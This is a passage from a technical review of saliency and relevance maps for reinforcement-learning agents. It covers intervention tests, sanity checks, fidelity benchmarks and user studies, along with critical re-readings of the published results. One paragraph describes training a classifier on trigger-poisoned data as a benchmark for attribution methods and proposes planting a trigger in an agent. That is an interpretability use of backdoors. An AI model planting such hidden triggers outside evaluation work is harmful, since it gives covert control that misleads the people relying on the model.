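| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper says that the correlations for the object maps are insignificant for all but one change, but its table shows that three of the four are significant. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even the largest correlation, 0.286, would account for only about 8 percent of the variation. The tests also overstate significance, because their results fit a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, although successive steps are very similar. When an agent died early, the researchers held its reward at the last value and set the saliency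 to zero. Both numbers then depart from the original run at the same time, which could produce a correlation by itself.

The map correctly marked the score as important, since altering the score changed how well the agent did, but it could not show how the agent used the score. Suppose an agent has learned to turn left when the score is 100 and right when it is 200. Hiding the score display might change the agent's output by the same amount in both cases, so the display would be equally bright on the map in both. If we show the agent 200 when the true score is 100, it turns the wrong way, but the map looks the same. A faithful map could therefore stay the same while the agent's play gets much worse.

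The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is correct either. A lookup table would fail if the score were wrong, but the agent might also fail because a display stuck at 50 late in the game never appeared in training. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent did badly just because one line segment was already filled in.

#### Nearby enemies

Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter on the maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured five enemies' distance from the player and brightness on the maps over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved bright enemies closer to the player or farther away.

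In the object maps, moving the enemies had almost no effect. The correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant. In ordinary play, one enemy had a correlation of −0.275, in the expected direction, and another had 0.119, in the opposite direction. (The paper also lists −0.298 for a third enemy, but this is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would fit the p-value of 0.35 beside it.)

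The blur maps fit the original impression better than Atrey and colleagues acknowledge. They write that they found no correlation, but their table shows significant correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 in ordinary play, so nearer enemies were somewhat brighter. When they moved the enemies, the correlation was significant for only one enemy, and it was weak (−0.126). That enemy was the brightest throughout and so supplied the most data. In the gradient maps, moving the enemies had no effect.

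Distance is also only a rough measure of danger. A retreating enemy two squares away may matter less than one five squares away that blocks the only exit. So even if an agent avoids enemies very well, a faithful map of it might not show a simple relationship between distance and brightness.

### Whether saliency should stay constant when objects move

Even a perfect map can fail these tests, which assume that because an agent's learned representation is fixed, its relation to saliency should survive any change that preserves the meaning of the scene. The convolutional layers of a standard Atari network respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it is on the screen, but the fully connected layers that follow have separate weights for each position. The network can therefore learn to respond to a tunnel on the left but not to the same tunnel on the right, especially if the agent always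 digs in the same place. A faithful map would then highlight the tunnel on the left but not on the right.

The Breakout result could mean that the map was wrong, or that the agent had learned about only one particular tunnel. The agent's behaviour could help to distinguish these explanations. If it still sent the ball into the moved tunnel while the patch on the map faded, the map would be missing something. If it stopped sending the ball there, the map would be right and the claim about aiming would be too general. Atrey and colleagues compared the maps but not the agent's shots. They conclude cautiously that the popular hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

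Huber and colleagues make a related criticism. In this kind of test, people inspect the maps both to form a hypothesis and to check it. When the hypothesis fails, it is unclear whether the map misrepresented the agent or people misread the map. Testing each claim also takes a lot of human effort.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against how people interpret saliency maps than against the maps themselves. They support Atrey and colleagues' recommendation to use the maps to suggest hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. However, Atrey and colleagues' own method is easiest to use with a simulator that researchers can edit, and they say that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory.

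### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to test maps without knowing the right answer. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

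Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, whose maps resemble those of an edge detector, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After the researchers randomised several layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the ranking of the pixels from most positive to most negative no longer resembled the original.

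Whether a method passes also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. This somewhat supports Rosynski and colleagues' use of guided backpropagation on agents, since game screens also contain many objects.

#### The same test on agents

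Huber and colleagues ran what they believe were the first sanity checks to compare several perturbation methods on any kind of model. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods, including the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME, and the sliding-patch occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus. In this study, occlusion scores each patch position by how much the Q-value of the chosen action drops.

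The last was RISE, which covers random parts of the frame many times. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ random masks, $p$ is the probability that a mask leaves a given cell visible, and $q$ is the Q-value of the action being explained. A pixel therefore scores high if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

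The comparison of maps before and after randomising the learned weights covered 1,000 states in each game and used three measures of similarity. Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods do for classifiers. LIME's maps had a high similarity on the measure that compares edges, probably because LIME always divides a given frame into the same patches, so the edges between patches stay in place whatever the weights are.

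The main exception was that the blur maps depended only weakly on the output layer. Huber and colleagues fixed this by scoring only the chosen action, using the occlusion formula. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. They suggest the original formula measures a general disturbance in the outputs because it adds up the changes for every action.

A short calculation supports this. Let $\Delta$ be the change that blurring a spot causes in the last hidden layer, and let $W$ be the weights of the output layer. The blur score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta\rVert^2$. If there are $n$ actions and the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score is

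$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta\rVert^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Even with a random output layer, the map will on average be bright wherever blurring changes the hidden layer, and the layers below the output still have their trained weights. For a single action without squaring, the change in output is $w \cdot \Delta$, where $w$ holds that action's weights and $\Delta$ is the change in the hidden layer. Over random weights, this averages zero and its sign depends on the weights drawn, so randomizing them scrambles the map. The repair removed both the squaring and the other actions, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

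Passing a sanity check does not show that a method's maps are right. A method could depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check only to identify methods that do not work at all, and they measure fidelity separately.

### Measuring fidelity by uncovering pixels

The fidelity test starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the screen, beginning with the pixels ranked highest by the map. If the map is faithful, the agent's output for the chosen action should rise quickly. The score is the area under the output curve, so a faster rise gives a higher score.

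They measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value for the original frame. The other was an estimate of that action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average over all actions:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} q(I,a')$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. A feature that shifts every Q-value by the same amount, like the hidden brick in the Breakout example, affects the first output but not the second.

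The table gives the average scores over 1,000 states per game when black pixels cover the frame. Huber and colleagues tested three versions of LIME that divide the picture differently, and the table includes one of them. The last column gives the scores for maps made of random numbers.

| Game | Output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
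| Ms. Pac-Man | Advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
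| Breakout | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

SARFA has the highest score for the advantage in every game except Breakout, but it is much weaker for the Q-value. This fits its design, since it gives zero to anything that shifts all the Q-values equally. Occlusion does not separate such shifts from effects on the choice of action, and it has the highest Q-value scores in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. Explaining why an agent moved left therefore requires a different method from explaining why it expects a high score. Classifiers have no direct equivalent of this problem, because their class scores do not contain an estimate of future reward.

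#### How the covering affects the result

The ranking changes when the test covers parts of the frame with random noise instead of black. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion with black patches then scores 0.54 for the Q-value, below the 0.85 of a random map. When Huber and colleagues switched to grey patches, the score rose to 2.98 in the noise test but fell to 0.32 in the black test, below the 0.53 of a random map. The same method can therefore score far above a random map or below one, depending on whether its patches resemble the covering used in the test. Noise drawn evenly between black and white averages to grey, which may be why grey patches score well in the noise test.

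In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps had the highest scores for the advantage when noise covered the frame. Grey occlusion and a blurred version of SARFA later beat the random maps by a modest margin. RISE came closest to working in all conditions, but it did considerably worse than the methods that suited each condition.

Some of the high scores are also odd. Scores are based on Q-values divided by the original frame's Q-value, so a fully uncovered frame always has a value of 1. A steady rise from 0 to 1 would give an area of 0.5, which is about what random maps get in three of the games. A score of 3.08 therefore seems to mean that partly covered frames had, on average, about three times the Q-value of the real frame. A map could score this high by uncovering pixels in an order that produces strange pictures whose Q-values the network overestimates. Blurred and masked frames in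 general have this problem, including those in the fidelity test.

Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings by trying 4,918 combinations and looking for high scores on the same kind of test. This is fairer than adjusting each map until it looks reasonable, which they warn against, but it also means the methods were compared on a measure they had been tuned for. The benchmark does not identify one best method.

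### Newer benchmarks

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared gradient methods with perturbation methods on agents in six environments: Breakout, Pong, three simple control tasks, and a commercial basketball game whose state has 520 numbers. One test adds a small amount of noise to the features a method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. In Breakout, the change was 1.81 for Integrated Gradients, 1.37 for the blur method and 1.23 for SARFA. They concluded that gradient methods were significantly more faithful on image games.

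The results for Pong are less clear. On the same measure, SARFA scored 2.38, the blur method 2.35 and Integrated Gradients 2.21. The test probably also favours gradient methods, because a gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes. Xiong and colleagues themselves point out that the test considers only the chosen action, while SARFA and the blur method also consider the other actions.

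They also introduced TabularSHAP, a method for states that are lists of measurements. It trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and calculates Shapley values for the trees. It came first in seven of eight comparisons that set features to zero, but was only average when the test added noise. As with the Atari maps, which method looks best depends on the test.

For classifiers, researchers have continued to develop tests with planted cues, which avoid much of this dependence. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that covering pixels produces unfamiliar pictures and randomising the weights produces a different model, so a poor result in either test may not be the map's fault. They instead train a classifier on data in which some pictures have a trigger pattern and a wrong label,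 so that the trigger controls its answer. To test a map, they take a picture with the trigger and replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with those from the clean version. If the map has found the trigger, the model's answer should return to the one it gives for the clean picture.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a similar design with pictures of dogs, ships and cars. It trains a classifier to associate a small patch with dogs, then adds the patch to pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the classifier called more of these ships dogs, and a larger share of the top 10 percent of pixels by relevance fell inside the patch. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some of them very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the shape, so any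 relevance assigned to the background is almost certainly an error.

Researchers could also plant a trigger in an agent, such as a small mark on the screen that makes it move left whatever else is happening. This would be a stricter version of the hint-pixel test, because they could confirm that the mark controls the action before looking at any map. It would still cover only cues that act immediately, not ones that affect a decision many steps later.

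Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, obtained a known correct answer in a different way, by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. Their two versions exactly match an existing emulator, in memory and pixels, on 64 games. Since they know every step from the joystick to the screen, they can check whether a gradient gives the right explanation. In a first demonstration on Space Invaders, the plain gradient was zero everywhere, as if the joystick had no effect on the screen. This happened because the cannon's position is a whole number, so there is no slope to measure. A smoothed version correctly put all its weight on the cannon.

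Maier and colleagues say their system is not yet a benchmark, and they have not used it to rank methods or study a trained agent. Researchers who know how the console works can check an explanation of the game, but they would still not know what information a trained network takes from the screen.

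## Studies of whether the maps help people

A faithful map is of little use if people misread it, and fidelity tests can't measure whether people read it correctly. Researchers therefore give people a task and compare their performance with and without a map. The task may be to solve a problem with the agent's help, judge whether the agent is sound, or predict what it will do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that asking people to rate an explanation is not enough, because ratings record their opinions and not whether the explanation helped them.

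### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with one made by SARFA, the blur method's formula, or the object method of Iyer and colleagues.

| | No map | SARFA | Blur | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

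SARFA maps helped players, while the other two kinds of map hurt them. Puri and colleagues observed that the blur maps often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the tactic. They also write that the object maps were marginally better than no map, but in their own table, players with object maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map and took about 25 seconds longer. In the introduction, they write that SARFA raised accuracy by nearly 25 percent and cut the time by 31 percent compared with existing approaches, but neither figure matches the table.

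The paper gives no margins of error. If the 600 attempts were split evenly, each condition had about 150, and SARFA's lead of 16 points over no map would be unlikely to arise by chance. But attempts by the same player or on the same puzzle are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be if they were.

Stockfish almost certainly found the right move in puzzles of this difficulty, so a map of what influenced its choice also hints at the answer. The experiment shows that SARFA gives good hints, but the players weren't asked how Stockfish chooses moves, so it doesn't show that they learned anything about that.

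### Judging an agent

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents, one that relied on the hint pixels and one that had to use the game itself. The students watched videos of both agents and answered questions, then watched the same videos with blur maps and answered again. The share who said the second agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 percent (11 students) to 58.1 percent (18 students). The share who chose the hint-reading agent fell from 48.4 to 25.8 percent, and the share who could not tell stayed at 16.1 percent.

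Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the agents twice or from guessing that the maps were supposed to change their minds. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have separated these effects. The students' comments suggest that the maps did help, because those who switched generally said they had seen the first agent attending to "the green dots".

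The sample is also small, and the paper doesn't report how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the sounder agent and none switched away, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 64 times. If ten switched to it and three switched away, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 11 times.

The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Before seeing the maps, 67.7 percent said the hint-reading agent used the ball. Afterwards, the same percentage said it used the hint pixels. This shows that people could read the maps. The hint pixels were the right answer in this case because the researchers had planted them as a cue.

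People can also judge an agent by watching a summary of its behaviour, made up of clips of selected moments. In 2021 Tobias Huber and colleagues combined such summaries with saliency maps in a user study. In a follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues describe the maps as lacking and replace them with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the parts expected from different types of reward. Reward decomposition also has the advantage of coming directly from the model that makes the decisions, whereas a saliency map is calculated afterwards.

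#### Working out what the agent wants

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could work out an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. In each question, participants saw game frames with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose its goal from the four options. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

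| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so the SARFA maps did not help. For every goal, the most common answer from people shown SARFA maps was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, they most often said that it was trying to eat dots.

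This is a hard test for SARFA, which is designed to explain the next action rather than a long-term goal. An agent that avoids ghosts and an agent that runs into them both need to know where the ghosts are, so a faithful map could mark the ghosts for both. Towers had also helped to develop the two explanations that did best. Some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. These limitations don't make the maps a good way to tell people what an agent is trying to do, but the survey doesn't show that the maps fail to explain the next action.

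The participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA maps, but only 24 percent of those answers were correct. The summary of expected rewards had the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding but the second-highest accuracy. Towers (2025) includes the same survey in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, and says that people preferred the explanations about the future, but these ratings support that claim only for the video.

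### Predicting the next action

To predict an agent's behavior, a person has to name the action it will take, even if that action is a mistake. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of image classifiers, scores predictions the same way, so a participant who correctly identifies a bird gets no credit if the model misidentified it. Participants were more confident when they named the right bird (2.95 on a four-point scale) than when they named the wrong one (2.32), so confidence can be more informative than it was for the SARFA maps.

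Iyer and colleagues tested 40 people using Ms. Pac-Man. The first test was whether people could match object maps to gameplay. Participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three map frames came from it or from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently. They were right 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 percent in the first half to 65.5 percent in the second.

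In the prediction task, participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important move. Half of them then saw the last three frames as ordinary screenshots, and half saw the same frames as object maps. The map group predicted 58.0 percent of the moves and the screenshot group 56.5 percent, a difference that was not significant. But the map group did not have the screenshots, which identified the objects and showed the walls. The experiment therefore tested maps as a replacement for screenshots, although most users would have both.

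The averages combine situations with very different results. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Of the people with screenshots, 75 percent predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Of those with maps, 60 percent predicted down, which is where the agent went. The maps seem to have stopped people from assuming that the agent would choose as they would. The map group also did better in one other situation, and the screenshot group did better in a third. None of these three differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing ten situations, although a test across all ten did find that the effect of the maps depended on the situation.

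#### Maps compared with types of reward

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition. The researchers recruited 124 people who had never studied AI and divided them into four groups, which saw maps, reward bars, both or neither. The bars showed the agent's estimate of each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to its own allies. At each of 14 decisions in the game with tanks and cities, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack. They saw its choice and any explanation only after predicting, so to predict well they had to learn from earlier decisions.

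The maps apparently didn't help people predict the agent's decisions. No group's predictions improved over the session, and which group did best varied from one decision to the next. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both tried to take everything into account, while those with neither used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", which happened to work. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

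Explanations did not guarantee success at the harder decisions either. In one, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, partly because of its own health. Everyone who had seen only reward bars got this wrong. Some people with both explanations got it right by combining them, but no group did better than guessing.

The explanations helped more when people had to describe the agent. At the end, participants wrote down how they thought it made decisions, and the researchers scored the answers. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and seeing maps had only a marginal one (p = 0.086).

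Reward bars helped people notice that the agent expected penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies, a flaw that its actions did not reveal. All eight people who mentioned this had seen reward bars. People who had seen maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 15 people who mentioned it, 10 had seen maps. Since about half of all participants saw maps, chance alone would produce 10 or more out of 15 about one time in seven.

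#### Newer studies

Several recent studies measure what people can do with an explanation, but most of them don't use maps. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next action first without and then with written explanations, the same fixed order that Greydanus and colleagues used. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to find what had caused an agent to fail. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a trial of text and audio explanations with 38 people who worked alongside an agent. Each group had 10 to 14 people, so the trial could detect only large effects.

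*ReShap* comes closest to relevance scores, because it calculates Shapley values for a Ms. Pac-Man agent. But its 50 participants read a decision tree that imitates the agent and predicted the tree's actions. One path checks in turn whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Someone could follow this path correctly without knowing what the features stand for, so the task measures whether people can read the tree more than whether they understand the agent.

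### Whether a wrong map could pass

A map could easily pass the puzzle test while being wrong about how the engine chose its move. If a chess coach marked the pieces involved in a tactic without looking at Stockfish's calculations, the marks would help players find the move even if Stockfish had chosen it for other reasons. Conversely, a faithful map of a weak engine would mark the pieces behind a bad move, and players who trusted it would do worse.

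Judging an agent is a better test, but only if the researchers know the right answer. A method that always marked the ball and the paddle, whatever the agent had learned, would make the hint-reading Breakout agent look sound, and people would probably rate it as highly trustworthy. The method would fail Greydanus and colleagues' comparison, because its maps of the two agents would look alike. Maier and colleagues count studies of human trust among the substitutes that researchers use when they have no known correct answer. Xiong and colleagues also warn that relying too much on human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive, since people tend to like simple ones.

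Prediction is the hardest of the three tests to pass with a wrong map, as long as people can't predict the agent without one. If the agent usually makes the move a sensible person would make, people can ignore the map and still score well. Situations like the choice between the cherry and the dots are therefore more informative than ordinary play.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly measured the effect of wrong maps, though for a simulated classifier. They showed 200 people curves whose class depended on a small peak or valley, with a heatmap over the part the classifier had supposedly used. The heatmap was in the right place for one group, but they shifted it for the others so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the highlighted area covered the peak or valley. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's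 answers for 20 new curves.

With correct heatmaps, people predicted 69.0 percent of the answers correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With heatmaps shifted to 85, 70 and 55 percent overlap, they predicted 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 percent. The drop at 85 percent overlap was too uncertain to count as an effect, but the drops at 70 and 55 percent were clear. People's sense of understanding fell less. With correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two least accurate versions, 40 and 37 percent still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict its answers, so a questionnaire alone would have missed much of the harm.

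Even among the 51 people who saw correct heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and only 12 of those 23 could say what pattern the classifier used. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. People who know Ms. Pac-Man could use that knowledge to make up for a wrong map, which would make the error harder to detect.

None of the studies of maps for agents asked people to solve puzzles or predict actions with deliberately wrong maps. This would be fairly easy to add for chess, because Puri and colleagues already had 100 puzzles on which strong players had marked the important pieces. If other players solved the puzzles as well with those marks as with SARFA's maps, the maps' benefit could come entirely from hinting at the solution, and would not be evidence that they describe Stockfish correctly.

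## Observation of agents in training and in applied settings

Most relevance maps in earlier studies came from one trained agent and a few chosen frames. Some researchers have instead calculated relevance scores at many points in training to see how the features an agent relies on change as it learns. Others have calculated them for agents used outside games, where a wrong explanation could mislead an engineer or an air traffic controller.

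### Early studies of whole training runs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, trained six deep Q-networks on Breakout. They saved 200 copies of each at regular intervals and ran LRP on every copy, always with the same recorded frames. Since the objects differ in size, they compared them by relative relevance:

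$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{relevance on the whole frame}} \times \frac{\text{area of the frame}}{\text{area of the object}}$$

If the ball covers 0.5 percent of the frame and receives 5 percent of the relevance, $r$ is 10, so its pixels are ten times as relevant as the average pixel.

The ball became relevant first, before the networks could play well, and the paddle followed soon after. About a fifth of the way through training, the agents began to dig tunnels at the sides of the wall, and relevance rose on the gaps in the outermost columns of bricks. Gradient maps of the same networks showed nothing there. The timing supports a link between the relevance and the digging, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test it by moving the tunnels or filling them in. Their measure covers only gaps at the two edges, so it can't show whether the networks would have recognised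 a tunnel elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues later gave reason to doubt that they would.

Network design and training affected these shifts. In a network with only one fully connected layer, relevance appeared on the ball and paddle early but never moved to the tunnel, and the network returned only three out of four balls. When the replay memory, the store of past experience that a deep Q-network learns from, held 5 million steps instead of 50,000, the shift to the tunnel came later and more suddenly, and more relevance ended up there.

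In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020; not the team that developed EDGE) compared agents' blur maps with where expert players look. The eye movements came from experts playing six Atari games, which were slowed down to give them time to look properly. Agents end up in situations that experts avoid, so the researchers trained a network to predict where a human would look and compared its predictions with the maps.

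The average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. A correlation of 0.320 accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation, although the gaze predictions themselves had a correlation of only 0.562 with real gaze. During training, the similarity between the maps and the predicted gaze had an average correlation of 0.813 with the agents' scores. Any two quantities that increase during training will be correlated, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a link. A comparison of trained agents from several other algorithms avoids this problem, and it still found a correlation of 0.631 between similarity and score.

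Guo and colleagues also examined the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's maps were less human-like than usual, and in one frame the map was dark over an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. They concluded that agents have trouble perceiving Montezuma's Revenge, whereas in the other two games they notice the right objects but make the wrong move. This is plausible, but a ghost right next to Ms. Pac-Man is an obvious thing to look at, so the maps might become just as human-like before a near miss. The researchers didn't compare losses with near misses.

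Human gaze is also an imperfect standard. In Breakout, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 relied mostly on the ball, while those with 0.9999 relied mostly on the display of remaining lives. People rarely look at that display because they can remember how many lives they have left, but an agent without memory has to read the number from the screen every time.

### Adding up relevance by object

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) went further by testing whether their scores matched the agents' behaviour. Their "attention" scores are mainly LRP relevance scores, not attention weights inside a network.

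The calculation runs LRP in the same two passes as *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, first to the last hidden layer and then to the pixels. The score of an object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of test inputs, $S$ the set of neurons kept from the first pass, $R_k$ the relevance of neuron $k$, $R^{(k)}_p$ the share of it that goes to pixel $p$, and $P_o$ the set of pixels that belong to the object. Suppose two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first gets 70 percent of its relevance from the bricks and the second gets 20 percent, the bricks score 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

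Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 inputs for every agent at every stage of training, so a change in the scores must come from the network's weights and not from the agent meeting different situations. This also makes it less likely that the method is just tracing edges, because the edges in the inputs stay the same.

#### Four algorithms with different weaknesses

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, are actor-critic methods that learn from the agent's recent play. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, learn Q-values from a replay memory. DQN is the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, and QR-DQN estimates the spread of possible returns for each action as well as the average.

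In Breakout, all four algorithms began similarly. Relevance moved away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and paddle before scores noticeably improved. Later the algorithms diverged, and in DQN and QR-DQN relevance increasingly returned to the bricks.

To find out whether this mattered, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

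$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{recoloured}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 0 means the agent played as well as before, and −1 means it lost all its reward. The results in the table are approximate.

| Algorithm | Final score | Relevance on the bricks | Change in reward with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | close to −1 |
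| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | close to −1 |

QR-DQN scored as well as A2C and PPO, so this weakness was not visible from its score. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms, so the agents were not reacting badly to just any large change on the screen.

The experiment is good evidence that the relevance scores reflected something real about the agents. It changes the game state instead of blurring the image, includes a control, and measures how the agents play instead of asking people to interpret a picture. But the percentages don't measure how much an agent depends on an object. A2C and PPO had about 20 percent of their relevance on the bricks, yet played no worse when the bricks changed colour. The bricks also cover far more of the screen than the ball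 does, and $h(o)$ lacks the kind of area correction that Lapuschkin and colleagues used. Comparing algorithms is safer than comparing objects, because the bricks are the same size for every algorithm.

A further experiment suggests that the replay memory is part of the cause. Beylier and colleagues trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million steps. Larger memories raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25 percent to about 60 percent. DQN agents with smaller memories also coped better with recoloured bricks than agents with larger memories that played at a similar level. This strengthens the link between relevance and behaviour, since both changed within a single algorithm. But the effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the experiment used only three agents for each memory size.

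The researchers repeated the main analysis with plain gradients, the blur method and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. All three also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more relevance for A2C and PPO than the other methods did, perhaps because noise spread relevance from nearby objects. Someone using only SmoothGrad might therefore have expected A2C and PPO to be vulnerable too.

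The final scores by object also differed between the algorithms in the other three games. The recolouring test covered only Breakout, so it is unknown whether those differences correspond to weaknesses too.

#### Pong with a second ball

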